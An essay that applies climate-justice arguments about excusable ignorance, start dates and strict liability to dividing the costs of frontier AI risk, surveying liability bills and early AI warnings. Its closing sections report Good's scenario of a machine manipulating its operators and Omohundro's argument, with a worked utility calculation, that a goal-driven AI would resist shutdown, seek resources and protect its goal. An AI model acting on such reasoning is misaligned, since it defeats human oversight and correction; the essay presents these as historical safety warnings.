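# Excusable ignorance and the start date for counting responsibility for AI risk

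## Why climate schemes start counting in 1990, and what the question is for AI

Schemes for sharing the costs of climate change often begin by adding up each country's past emissions. They rest on the polluter pays principle, which holds that those who caused a harm should bear its costs in proportion to their contribution. These schemes need a start date, which is the year from which past contributions count towards a party's share of the costs.

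Many climate schemes start counting emissions in 1990, usually on the grounds that people who burned coal and oil before then could not reasonably have known they were harming the climate, so it would be unfair to charge anyone for it now. Philosophers call this excusable ignorance, which means not knowing that an act is harmful when nobody could reasonably have expected you to know. The choice of year matters because so much was emitted earlier. In *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions* (2014), the philosopher Ewan Kingston estimated that more than half of all the carbon dioxide humanity had by then released from fossil fuels was released before 1990.

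A similar question arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and governments already spend money on testing these models, guarding them against misuse and researching how to control them, and if something goes badly wrong, there will also be damage to pay for. If these costs should be divided according to past contribution, someone has to decide the year from which developers should have known they were imposing a risk on others. A firm or country that built frontier AI before that year (an early entrant) would not be charged for that earlier work, while one that began later (a late entrant) would be charged for everything it has built.

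### What ignorance excuses

Kingston gives the example of a walker on a mountain path who spits an orange pip over the edge and sets off a rockslide that does harm below. Few people would hold the walker morally responsible. The walker did not know that the pip would cause harm and, just as important, had no way of knowing, because there was no evidence that the mountainside was so unstable.

Now suppose a sign at the start of the path had warned of loose rock. A walker who passed it without reading it knows no more than before, but has a much weaker excuse. This is culpable ignorance, which means not knowing about a danger because one failed to look into it despite having reason to suspect it. The sign is an example of notice, a public warning or rule after which a party can no longer say it did not know. Most arguments about start dates are about when notice was given and whether it was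 clear enough to understand.

Even where ignorance is a valid excuse, it is easy to overstate what it excuses. It might cancel blame, the duty to pay or the duty to stop, but it does not affect all three equally.

The question of blame is easy to answer. Kingston describes a foreman who sends a team of grape pickers to a patch miles from the one they had planned to work on, where a small meteorite that no one could have predicted kills them. The pickers lost their lives, which they had a right to, but nobody wants to call the foreman's decision unjust, however severe the outcome. Likewise, however terrible climate change will be, that does not by itself show that the people who started it are to blame.

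Deciding who should pay is harder, because someone has to bear the cost even if early emitters are not morally responsible for the effects of their emissions, as Kingston thinks. If nobody pays, the cost stays with the victims, who will mainly be poor people in the tropics. If recent emitters pay for all the damage, old and new, then countries that industrialised late pay for more than they caused, which goes against the spirit of the polluter-pays principle used to justify charging them. Kingston suggests applying that principle to recent emissions and another rule, such as ability to pay, to emissions from the era of ignorance.

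Innocent people also owe something in some ordinary cases. Someone who receives stolen goods in good faith usually has to give them back, and under strict liability people pay for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. Kingston doubts that either idea applies to the early emitters. A buyer of stolen goods at least knows that the goods are worth something and belong to somebody, whereas early emitters did not know that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb their gases was a resource. Other philosophers disagree, so for now one can say only that the early emitters' unavoidable ignorance clears them of blame, and whether they should still pay remains an open question.

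The duty to stop is different, because ignorance can only postpone it. A walker who has just seen a spat-out pip cause a landslide should not spit another, whether or not we hold them responsible for the first. Kingston finds it plausible that most present emissions are unjust because people produce them knowing their effects. A start date therefore has no bearing on whether anyone may continue. If an AI developer could prove that nobody in 2012 could have foreseen the risk, its actions that year would not count towards its responsibility, but this would not justify anything it does today.

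### How a start date enters the sums

*The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, November 2008) proposed a way to divide the cost of an emergency climate programme among all the world's countries. It drew on the United Nations climate convention, under which countries protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The framework expresses both responsibility and capability as numbers.

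Responsibility (*R*) is a country's share of the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since the start year *T*, with one large exemption. Baer and colleagues leave out any emissions that come from consumption below a "development threshold", which they set at $7,500 per person per year after adjusting for purchasing power. That is a quarter above their estimate of a global poverty line. Their argument is that cooking and keeping warm should not put anyone in debt to the rest of the world. So:

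*R* = (a country's emissions since *T*, minus its below-threshold emissions since *T*) ÷ (the same difference for the whole world)

Capacity (*C*) is the country's share of all the income in the world that lies above the same threshold. The responsibility and capacity index (*RCI*) is then a weighted sum:

*RCI* = *aR* + *bC*, where *a* + *b* = 1

The main calculations set *a* and *b* to 0.5 and *T* to 1990. With figures projected to 2010, the United States has 36.4% of the world's responsibility and 29.7% of its capacity, and so about 33% of the bill. China, with a fifth of the world's population, has 5.2% of the responsibility and 5.8% of the capacity, and so 5.5% of the bill. India and Japan had emitted similar amounts since 1990, but Japan's responsibility is 7.3% and India's is 0.3%, because nearly all of India's emissions came from people living below the threshold and were therefore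 exempt.

*T* appears only in *R*, so the weight *a* determines how much the choice of year can change a country's share of the bill. If an earlier start adds ten points to a country's responsibility, its share rises by ten points when *a* is 1, by five when *a* is 0.5, and not at all when *a* is 0, because the index then depends only on ability to pay.

Because the shares always add up to 100%, leaving out emissions from before 1990 shifts some of the cost from early emitters to everyone else without reducing the total. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start year would lower the responsibility of developing countries relative to industrialised ones. This is the unfairness to late industrialisers that Kingston worries about, although the capacity term reduces it, since half of the cost depends on income regardless of past emissions.

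### Why 1990

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has scientists assess climate research for governments, completed its First Assessment Report in August 1990. The IPCC describes the report as the coordinated work of hundreds of specialists from all over the world. The *Policymakers Summary* of the scientific volume opens with a list under the words "We are certain of the following". One item on the list is that human emissions are "substantially increasing the atmospheric concentrations" of greenhouse gases.

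The scientists were certain that the gases were building up and that a natural greenhouse effect already keeps the Earth warmer than it would otherwise be. They discussed how much warming would follow, and how fast, further on, and the same summary has a section headed "How much confidence do we have in our predictions?" and another on how to reduce the uncertainties. The convention of counting from 1990 therefore required an authoritative public statement that people were changing the atmosphere, with good reason to expect harm from it, but not certainty about that harm. Arguing that counting for AI cannot begin until the harm is certain means applying a stricter standard than the one used for climate.

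Baer and colleagues say they chose 1990 because the report made the risks "widely and publicly evident" that year. They acknowledge that some people knew of the risks earlier. They trace the idea that emissions might be dangerous to the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius in 1896, and note that it appeared in some university courses in the 1940s and in studies by President Johnson's administration in the 1960s. Some advisers to American presidents had therefore known for decades by 1990. Kingston adds that scientists held major meetings on the possible effects of human activity on the global climate as early as 1970.

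Kingston also explains why a reasonable person could have come across the idea in 1950 and thought little of it. Carbon dioxide is part of the natural cycle of respiration and photosynthesis, and even in 1950 fossil fuels accounted for less than 1% of the carbon going into the air from all sources. People then thought of pollution as something that fouled a particular river or town. The first recognition that local pollutants could have global effects is usually dated to 1962, when Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*. This seems right, and it means that finding an early warning in print isn't enough to show that ignorance was inexcusable. One also has to ask how the warning looked to people who read it at the time and didn't know it was correct.

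The framework's own history gives no clear date for when ignorance stopped being an excuse. Baer and colleagues describe a gradual change. Ignorance was at first "entirely excusable", but warnings accumulated and governments dismissed them. With some help from corporate propaganda, inaction from ignorance turned into what they call "active inaction", until at some point the need for rapid cuts was obvious and nobody could still claim innocence. Their formula, however, has a sharp cutoff, so a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1989 counts for nothing and a tonne emitted in 1990 counts in full.

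A scheme could instead multiply each year's emissions by a number between zero and one for how much that year's emitters ought to have known. But countries would then have to agree on a hundred or so numbers instead of one, which is hard to imagine. Kingston concedes that any date for the end of excusable ignorance "must be a crude approximation", because people in different places became aware at different times. Baer and colleagues likewise claim only that earlier emissions were "usually (though not always)" made in ignorance, and accept that an earlier year can be defended.

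The right start date therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. The year 1990 is a good choice if the test is wide public knowledge, but a date in the 1960s fits better, at least for the United States, if the test is what the best-informed people in power knew. The earlier date would add a quarter of a century of heavy emissions to the count.

Baer, Athanasiou and their two co-authors later built a more general tool, the *Climate Equity Reference Calculator* of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where two of them worked. It lets users set the weights, how much more richer people count, and whether the count starts in 1850, 1950 or 1990. SEI says explicitly that there is no single "correct" result. Other analysts have started their counts in 1960, 1970 or 1992, the year of the climate convention.

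An 1850 start date can't be justified on the grounds that emitters should have known better by then, because it is 46 years before Arrhenius's 1896 paper. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth and Jubilee South still used it in a map of national fair shares. They combined it with equal weights, which Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) presented as a "high equity" profile. Anyone who picks 1850 must think that ignorance does not cancel the duty to pay, or that the duty has another source, such as the wealth that early industry left behind.

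### The question for AI

People who write about AI governance have already started to borrow from climate law. The clearest case is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a group of mostly Chinese experts led jointly by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They complain that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and have hardly any influence on the decisions. They propose a "differentiated responsibility-sharing mechanism", citing the climate convention's common but differentiated responsibilities as a precedent. Under this mechanism, a country's obligations would depend on its level of development, its technological capacity and the state of its governance, while the leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models.

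Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) also draw lessons from climate policy in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They want to hold the leading developers and states accountable because of their "disproportionate power and leverage", and want safety requirements that do not perpetuate old inequalities between countries.

All of these criteria concern who is rich, who is technically advanced and who has leverage now. In terms of the index, they include a version of *C* but not *R*, and a scheme without *R* doesn't need a start date. No published proposal for AI appears to set one.

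The omission is a little surprising, given where the principle came from. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts, developing nations rallied behind differentiated responsibilities because they held the industrialised nations responsible for the stock of greenhouse gases already in the air. The past was the whole point. (The report that the institute was summarising does propose an overhauled version of the principle for AI, but for the carbon emissions that AI causes, which is a separate problem from the risk of the models themselves.)

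Putting *R* back in requires something to count. The nearest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide is probably training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It is a rough substitute, because a tonne emitted in 1950 has much the same effect on the atmosphere as one emitted in 2000, while older compute is harder to weigh against newer compute. A language model from 2019 poses little danger now, but the research behind it helped make later, more dangerous models possible, so one could count it for a lot or for very little. Climate accounting has a milder version of this problem. Baer and colleagues point out that they could have measured cumulative emissions, the part still in the atmosphere, the warming so far, or the warming still to come.

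AI is an easier case than climate change in one respect. A long-standing objection to counting old emissions is that many of the emitters are dead, so the burden falls on descendants who had no say. Frontier AI is young enough that most of the firms that built it are still in business, often with some of the same people in charge. One can therefore ask them what they knew ten or fifteen years ago.

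Neither Kingston nor Baer and colleagues wrote about AI, so any start date for AI extends their reasoning and should not be attributed to them. The earliest candidate dates come from individual warnings, from Alan Turing's in 1951 to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. These are comparable to Arrhenius's work, or perhaps to that of the presidential advisers, depending on who read them. The next candidate is 2015, when many AI researchers signed open letters about the future of their field.

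The year 2023 is a good candidate for the start date if the test is wide and public knowledge, as it was for Baer and colleagues. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) records that in that year a White House strategy document listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term dangers, the British prime minister acknowledged the threat, and the UN Secretary-General ranked it with nuclear war. Someone who wants a closer match for the IPCC's report, in which scientists from many countries assessed the evidence together, might prefer to start with the International AI Safety Report of 2025. A stricter view would start the count only with the first binding law, on the ground that until then nobody had told developers they would be held responsible for anything.

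Others reject the idea of a start year. Some of them hold that ignorance never excuses anyone from paying, so every frontier model ever built should count. Others would charge whoever has profited from AI or can best afford it, regardless of who built which models.

The disagreement is partly about how much a developer must have been able to know before ignorance stops being an excuse, and whether a published argument is enough or it takes a consensus, an official statement or a law. It is also about how each start date changes the shares of responsibility, because a date that excuses early developers may shift their share to the firms and countries that came after them.

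## The view that ignorance excuses no one from paying

The simplest approach is to set no start date and count every frontier model a developer has ever built towards its share of responsibility. On this view, a developer that could not have known its models were dangerous is free of blame but must still repair the damage they cause. The arguments for this view come from writing on climate change and rest on several different ideas, some of which apply to AI better than others.

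### Paying for damage without being punished

The philosopher Henry Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children: clean up your own mess. People who have to clean up are less likely to make messes that do more harm than good. The rule is also a matter of fairness, because someone who keeps the benefit of a mess and leaves the harm to others has gained at their expense. The others may ask that person to carry extra burdens until the advantage is gone.

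Shue thinks rich countries confuse punishment with responsibility when they reply that nobody foresaw the damage. It would be unfair to punish the owners of early coal-burning factories, for example by charging them double or triple damages, because they could not have known what their carbon dioxide was doing. But charging them only for the damage they did is not a punishment. Shue also argues from respect: if I break something and expect you to clean it up, I am treating you as my servant rather than my equal.

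This is a good argument for not leaving the cost with the victims, but a weaker one for charging whoever caused the damage, because someone else could pay. Kingston points out that national funds can pay for disaster relief, and nobody becomes anybody's servant when they do. For climate change, the difference is small in practice, since the countries best able to pay are mostly the ones that emitted early. For AI, taxpayers would probably pay instead. A firm would then keep the profits from a model while the public paid for the damage, which is close to what Shue objects to.

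Stephen Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, calls the ignorance defence "far from decisive". If the harm to the world's poor is severe and they cannot protect themselves, he finds it odd to say that rich nations owe them nothing, especially when those nations could help fairly easily and can do so largely because of the activity that caused the harm. This reasoning depends partly on wealth, however, so an early emitter that had stayed poor would owe much less.

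Eric Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, appeals first to the law. He writes that in almost every country ignorance exempts nobody from civil liability or criminal punishment, though he grants that both are often lower when the person did not know. His claim is too strong, because a criminal conviction normally requires a guilty mind, which a person who could not have known the facts usually lacks.

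His other argument doesn't depend on the law at all. The atmosphere can absorb only so much, everyone who ever lives has an equal claim to that capacity, and some countries have used more than their share. Neumayer measures the excess as a historical emission debt (*HED*), which he adds up over every year from a start year *s* to an end year *e*:

*HED* = sum of (a country's emissions − its share of world population × world emissions)

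He counts only emissions that are still in the atmosphere in the end year. If a country had 5% of the world's people in some year and produced 25% of that year's surviving emissions, its debt grows by the difference, 20% of the world total for that year. The formula does not include what anyone knew at the time. Likewise, a person who eats someone else's lunch owes them a lunch even if he didn't know whose it was.

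Neumayer's argument is hard to apply to AI because AI has no obvious equivalent of the atmosphere. A firm that trained a large model in 2019 did not use up other firms' entitlement to train one. But his formula counts past emissions without weighting them all equally. Older emissions count for less as the gas decays, and one could likewise count an old model only to the extent that its effects persist. He would also accept a start year *s* in the twentieth century, because earlier borders and records are unreliable, not because earlier emitters were ignorant.

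### Responsibility for outcomes

Alexa Zellentin (2015), in *Compensation for Historical Emissions and Excusable Ignorance*, argues from corrective justice, which concerns repairing the harm one party does to another. She relies on a notion of outcome responsibility, the political philosopher David Miller's term for crediting or debiting someone with a result without praising or blaming them. A clumsy gardener, for example, is responsible in this sense for a disappointing garden, though nobody considers it a moral failing. Miller distinguishes this from remedial responsibility, the duty to put a bad situation right.

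Daniel Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, reports that Zellentin first denies that early industrialisers were wholly innocent. She says they had some indication that industry threatened the environment, so they could have known they were starting something they did not fully control, with effects they could not foresee. She then argues that anyone who infringes another person's rights, even blamelessly, owes that person a remedy. She answers the objection that individuals did the emitting by arguing that states are the right parties to charge, because they exist partly to protect their citizens from the unwanted consequences of what people do.

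The claim that early industrialisers knew they were not in control applies fairly well to developers of large AI models, who know they cannot predict everything a model will be able to do once it is trained. But a researcher who trained a small image classifier in 2012 had no particular reason to feel that events were getting out of control, so the claim is a poor fit for earlier work.

The remaining claim, that a blameless infringement is enough, goes too far on its own. Butt borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. B comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in the hallway. One evening, through a series of unpredictable coincidences, this releases a flash of electricity in the house next door and badly burns the neighbour. Butt sees no compelling reason to make B pay. The burn is more like a natural disaster, and if the community helps victims of natural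 disasters, it should help the neighbour too. If Butt is right, causing harm isn't enough to create a duty to repair it, and anyone who wants early emitters to pay has to explain how they differ from B.

Butt's own answer is that B would have left the switch alone if he had known. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that early emitters were blameless, and asks whether knowledge would have changed what they did. If we are convinced that they would have carried on, their innocence does not go "all the way down", and the cost should stay with them. His example is a company that makes a pesticide from either of two substances, X and Y, which cost the same. It learns that X makes people ill but goes on using both, depending on which is easier to buy. Y later turns out to be just as harmful, which no test had shown. The company can hardly claim that it would have stopped using Y if it had known.

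For climate change, Butt thinks the evidence is strong enough to meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The industrial powers spent much of the period conquering and exploiting other peoples, so it is hard to believe that concern for those peoples' descendants would have made them limit their emissions. Emissions also kept rising after evidence of climate change emerged. He admits that governments can act on such evidence, as they did in the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

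Kian Mintz-Woo (2023), in *Compensation Duties*, sets out the obvious rebuttal that what people did after 1990 is only a clue to what they would have done in 1890 with the same knowledge. By 1990 they depended on power stations, roads and suburbs that ran on fossil fuel, and giving it up is harder than never starting to use it. Butt anticipates this, so he also relies on the moral record of the empires.

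Butt's question applies more directly to AI firms than to Victorian factory owners, because the same organisations existed before and after the public warnings. Firms that had built frontier models before 2023 went on to build larger ones. That counts against them, though by then they had investors and staff to answer to, and some would say that they could stop only if their rivals did. A firm that had once withheld a model after discovering a danger could cite that in its defence. A firm that had released a model despite a known danger would be in the position of the pesticide company if a second, unforeseen danger then caused the harm.

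Butt's test therefore neither sets a start date nor rules one out for everyone. It would hold some firms responsible for their early work and excuse others, depending on how they have behaved since. That seems fairer than treating all ignorance alike, but it would be very hard to administer, since every firm would have a reason to dispute what it would have done in a year when nobody asked. For those who doubt the full claim, Butt offers a softer version in which failing the test weakens the excuse of ignorance but doesn't remove it.

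### What is owed besides money

Laura García-Portela (2020), in *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, thinks the dispute's focus on who pays has led both sides to treat the matter as all or nothing. She separates the claim that ignorant emitters bear no moral responsibility from the claim that they owe no compensation. She rejects the first and leaves the second open.

García-Portela takes her account of responsibility from the philosopher Angela Smith. On this account, people are responsible for something if others can sensibly ask them to justify it and it affects their relations with those others. Others can sensibly ask me to justify a decision, even a good one, but not my poor eyesight. García-Portela argues that early emitters did make a decision, or should have, because there were reasons for and against emitting from fairly early on. In 1938, Guy Callendar presented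 data linking rising temperatures with rising carbon dioxide. Emitters may have been right to think that the benefits of industry outweighed such uncertain evidence, but they are still answerable for the choice.

To explain what early emitters owe, she uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He should not have to pay as though he had been careless, but we would think he had done something wrong if he told the parents only that it was not his fault and drove off. Williams called the feeling we expect of him agent-regret, which only the person who did the thing can have. By analogy, early emitters owe symbolic reparation, meaning a public acknowledgement that their actions caused the harm and a statement of regret. It can also include telling the truth about what happened and guaranteeing not to do it again.

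García-Portela concedes that expecting the driver to show regret may not be the same as saying he has a duty to. Her argument has another weakness, which she doesn't discuss: her evidence that emitters made a choice is also evidence that they had some inkling of the danger. Stronger evidence of a choice therefore makes it harder to call them ignorant, and the evidence doesn't apply to emitters who had no inkling at all.

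Symbolic reparation may be less lenient than it sounds, because it could require AI firms to give a full account of what their staff knew about the risks and when they knew it. That account would be some of the best evidence for choosing a start date, and firms might prefer to pay money instead.

### Kingston's objections, applied to AI

Kingston says that Shue, Neumayer and Gardiner all appeal to strict liability. Gardiner mentions it only in a footnote, where he notes that American courts have upheld it in several environmental cases. Neither Shue's point about respect nor Neumayer's about shares needs a legal precedent. Kingston's objections are strongest against anyone who relies on the court precedent.

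He begins with emitters who no longer exist. He roughly estimates that people who are now dead released about half of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1750. Strict liability cannot make them pay, although it might make a living person who was careful pay. This problem will matter for AI firms mainly if some of them go bankrupt.

Kingston also argues, following the philosopher Derek Bell, that environmental law usually reserves strict liability for dangerous or unusual activities. In the United States, strict liability does not cover activities "of common usage", and burning coal and oil was extremely common. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so this objection would not protect them. It would still protect ordinary users and the many businesses that build products on other firms' models, because using the models is common.

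It is harder to say whether the training was dangerous. People who store explosives know that explosives explode, even if they don't know what will set them off. Strict liability makes them pay when their precautions fail, but it is much less clear that it should make someone pay who had no reason to think the activity dangerous. This hardly matters for frontier models built in the last few years. For the earliest ones, developers can again plead ignorance, because someone has to decide from which year training counted as dangerous in the way storing explosives does.

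Another objection is lack of notice. Kingston cites the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, who holds that strict liability usually requires telling people beforehand that they will be responsible for the bad effects of what they do. A scientist's warning about the danger does not meet this requirement, because it does not tell people that they will have to pay. AI developers can fairly object that expecting lawsuits over carelessness or defective products, as they always could have, is not the same as being told they would pay however careful they were. This seems to me the most serious objection to charging them for the past.

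These points reflect a worry that strict liability has no moral basis of its own. Kingston quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that lawmakers had sacrificed an important principle to get more people to comply. If the purpose is compliance, applying the rule to past conduct gains nothing. With AI, however, there is one practical reason to apply it to past conduct. The evidence of what a developer knew is mostly in the developer's own files, and a rule that ignores pleas of ignorance spares victims from having to disprove them.

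David Weisbach raises a different difficulty in *Negligence, Strict Liability, and Responsibility for Climate Change*. He argues that claims for past emissions would have to rest on strict liability and drop the usual requirement to link a particular injurer to a particular victim. Even then, they would support only a single payment, not a continuing duty to cut emissions. If a particular AI model helps someone attack a hospital, that link may be easy to establish. But much of the money at issue for AI goes to testing and safety research, before there is a victim. Strict liability is a rule about damage, so it can't be used to decide how to divide the cost of prevention.

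### A model bill on strict liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, model legislation that any American state could adopt. The act would treat developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would have to pay for any catastrophic harm the model caused, regardless of fault, and could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own or in an unexpected way.

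Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness in at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and that develop or control a model capable of such harm. Users, universities and businesses that only build on such a model are exempt. The institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, and argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer keeps the evidence inside its labs.

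The bill would take effect 90 days after enactment, though each state could change that period, and it has no clause on earlier conduct. American courts generally presume that a new law does not apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature plainly said so, so the bill would almost certainly not cover harm done before it took effect. It is less clear whether it would cover a later catastrophe caused by a model trained before that date, because the training that the bill classes as dangerous would predate the law.

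The bill does look back in another way. It makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable, including those who worked on a predecessor of the model that did the harm. If a late entrant built a model on an early entrant's model and the new one caused a catastrophe, victims could recover the whole sum from either company. That company could then claim a contribution from the other in proportion to how far each had caused the harm. A court would consider how close each company's work was to the harm in time and function, and would exclude anyone whose contribution was too remote. Older work would count for less because it had less to do with the harm, regardless of what its developers knew.

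Under this arrangement, victims can still collect everything from the late entrant if the early one has gone bankrupt, but the late entrant then has no one to share the payment with. A company that left the field before reaching 10²⁶ operations would owe nothing under the bill, even if its research had made the later model possible.

Ignorance can also excuse developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run or modify it. Under the bill, they are liable for five years after release, but only for harm that was "reasonably foreseeable". Their liability therefore depends partly on what they could have known, even though the bill was written to remove questions of fault.

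Congress might also prevent states from passing such a law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and put AI firms under a duty of care. A firm under that duty pays if it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that judgment depends largely on what it could have foreseen. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. By contrast, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Nicholas Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

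### An AI superfund

In *Building an AI Superfund*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) proposed a scheme modeled on a Vermont law that charges companies for the state's climate costs in proportion to their past emissions. He suggested that a state could add up what it spends on recovering from harms that AI helped to cause and bill the companies that contributed most.

Frazier gives two examples. If cyberattacks increased over the next five years and investigators could trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI, the developers of those models would pay part of the public cost of recovery. He acknowledges that being able to trace the harm is a big assumption. In the second example, if economists could identify which large companies had caused the most unemployment by adopting AI, those companies would help pay for retraining and for supporting the affected families. Frazier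 answers the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay by pointing out that carmakers are responsible for defective cars even though they aren't responsible for bad drivers.

He thinks the bill might be easier to divide because so few firms build the leading models. He counted 45 foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products rely, from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alone, and noted that some had more than 100 million monthly users. Dividing the bill by number of users would give different shares from dividing it by training compute. If it were divided by users, a late entrant with a very popular product could owe more than an early one whose models hardly anybody used.

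Frazier advised policymakers to watch how Vermont's law fared before designing their own, and he did not draft a bill himself. He worried, among other things, that courts might find Vermont had punished companies for conduct that was legal at the time. An AI superfund would face the same challenge if it charged companies for old models. But Frazier set no start year, and the harms he imagined were all in the future.

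Frazier also does not argue that ignorance is no excuse. He describes Vermont's law as a form of strict liability, but he would charge AI companies because they are "knowingly" causing problems for society and could slow down if they chose to. Such a fund might still bill a developer that had honestly known nothing of the risk, but his argument would not explain why that developer should pay.

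## Counting from the early warnings, 1951 to 2014

Another approach is to deny that anyone building general AI was ever excusably ignorant of the risk. General AI means a machine that can do practically any mental task a person can, and people published warnings about it decades before anyone had a realistic plan for building one. On this view, anyone who set out to build it had either read the warnings or neglected to, so all of their work should count toward their responsibility. The strength of this argument depends on how good the warnings were.

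### Turing, Wiener and Good

Printed warnings are easy to find if one goes back far enough. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins in 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and urged people to destroy them all. Electronic computers did not exist then, so it would be absurd to hold anyone responsible for AI on the basis of Butler's essay.

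The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), who knew computers well, described how machines might learn and improve in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture for a BBC radio discussion programme. As Muehlhauser quotes him, he thought it probable that they "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". He had no machine that could do this, and he did not say whether people would be worse off with machines in charge.

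Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a real example in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described IBM's programs for playing draughts, which scored each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. The learning versions also reviewed past games and adjusted the weight of each factor to fit the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmer, although they were still clumsy at finishing a game.

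Wiener worried that a machine might act too fast for people to realise in time that they should turn it off. He compared this to a nervous disorder in which the patient's muscles work but send back no signal about their position, so the patient falls over. If we can't intervene, he wrote, we had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one we want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory set to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while the country it was defending was destroyed.

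Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's draughts program, rejected Wiener's argument in *Science* a few months later. He said that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He later commented on another of Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he described Wiener's concern as an "obsession".

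Few people could judge the program's abilities better than Samuel. But his answer doesn't address the bottle factory, which, like the program, has no will, yet ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Later writers worried most about the subsidiary intentions that Samuel found harmless.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how machines might pull so far ahead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need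 ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this famous passage often leave out the condition.

The 1965 paper is an odd warning to rely on, because Good opens it by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. He was more explicit about the danger elsewhere. In 1959, as Muehlhauser records, he wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why cutting off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the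 question and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

In 1998 Good changed his mind about the opening sentence and wrote that "survival" should probably be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. But he wrote this in a biographical note for an award ceremony, where nobody read it aloud. Barrat found it only after Good's death, among papers his former assistant had kept, so no developer could have known about it before then.

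Good's predictions about timing also gave readers a reason to doubt him. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that intelligent machines would arrive in 1978, though he admitted he might be wrong. Three years later he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the century, according to quotations collected by organism.earth. By 2001 both dates had passed, and a sensible reader could have concluded that his other claims were wrong too.

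### Omohundro and Bostrom

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In March 2008 he presented the argument in Memphis to people who were trying to build general AI, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he told them that it applied to all the systems they had been discussing.

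His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win while it is switched off, so it will try to avoid being switched off. More computing power would help it win, so it will try to get more, no matter who that hurts. If someone changed its goal, it would stop trying to win at chess, so it will protect the goal too. Nobody has to program these behaviors, because they follow from the goal of winning.

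To explain why a machine would pursue a goal so consistently, Omohundro turned to economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money and never ending up better off. A theorem says that an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising expected utility:

*EU*(*a*) = the sum, over every possible outcome *o*, of *P*(*o* given *a*) × *U*(*o*)

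Here *a* is an action, *P* is the probability the agent gives to an outcome and *U* is how much it values that outcome. Suppose the robot values each win at 1 and expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone unplugs it. Any action that lowers the chance of shutdown by one percentage point is then worth ten wins, and the robot should take it if doing so means giving up fewer than ten. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite its own software would remove its inconsistencies and grow closer to this ideal agent.

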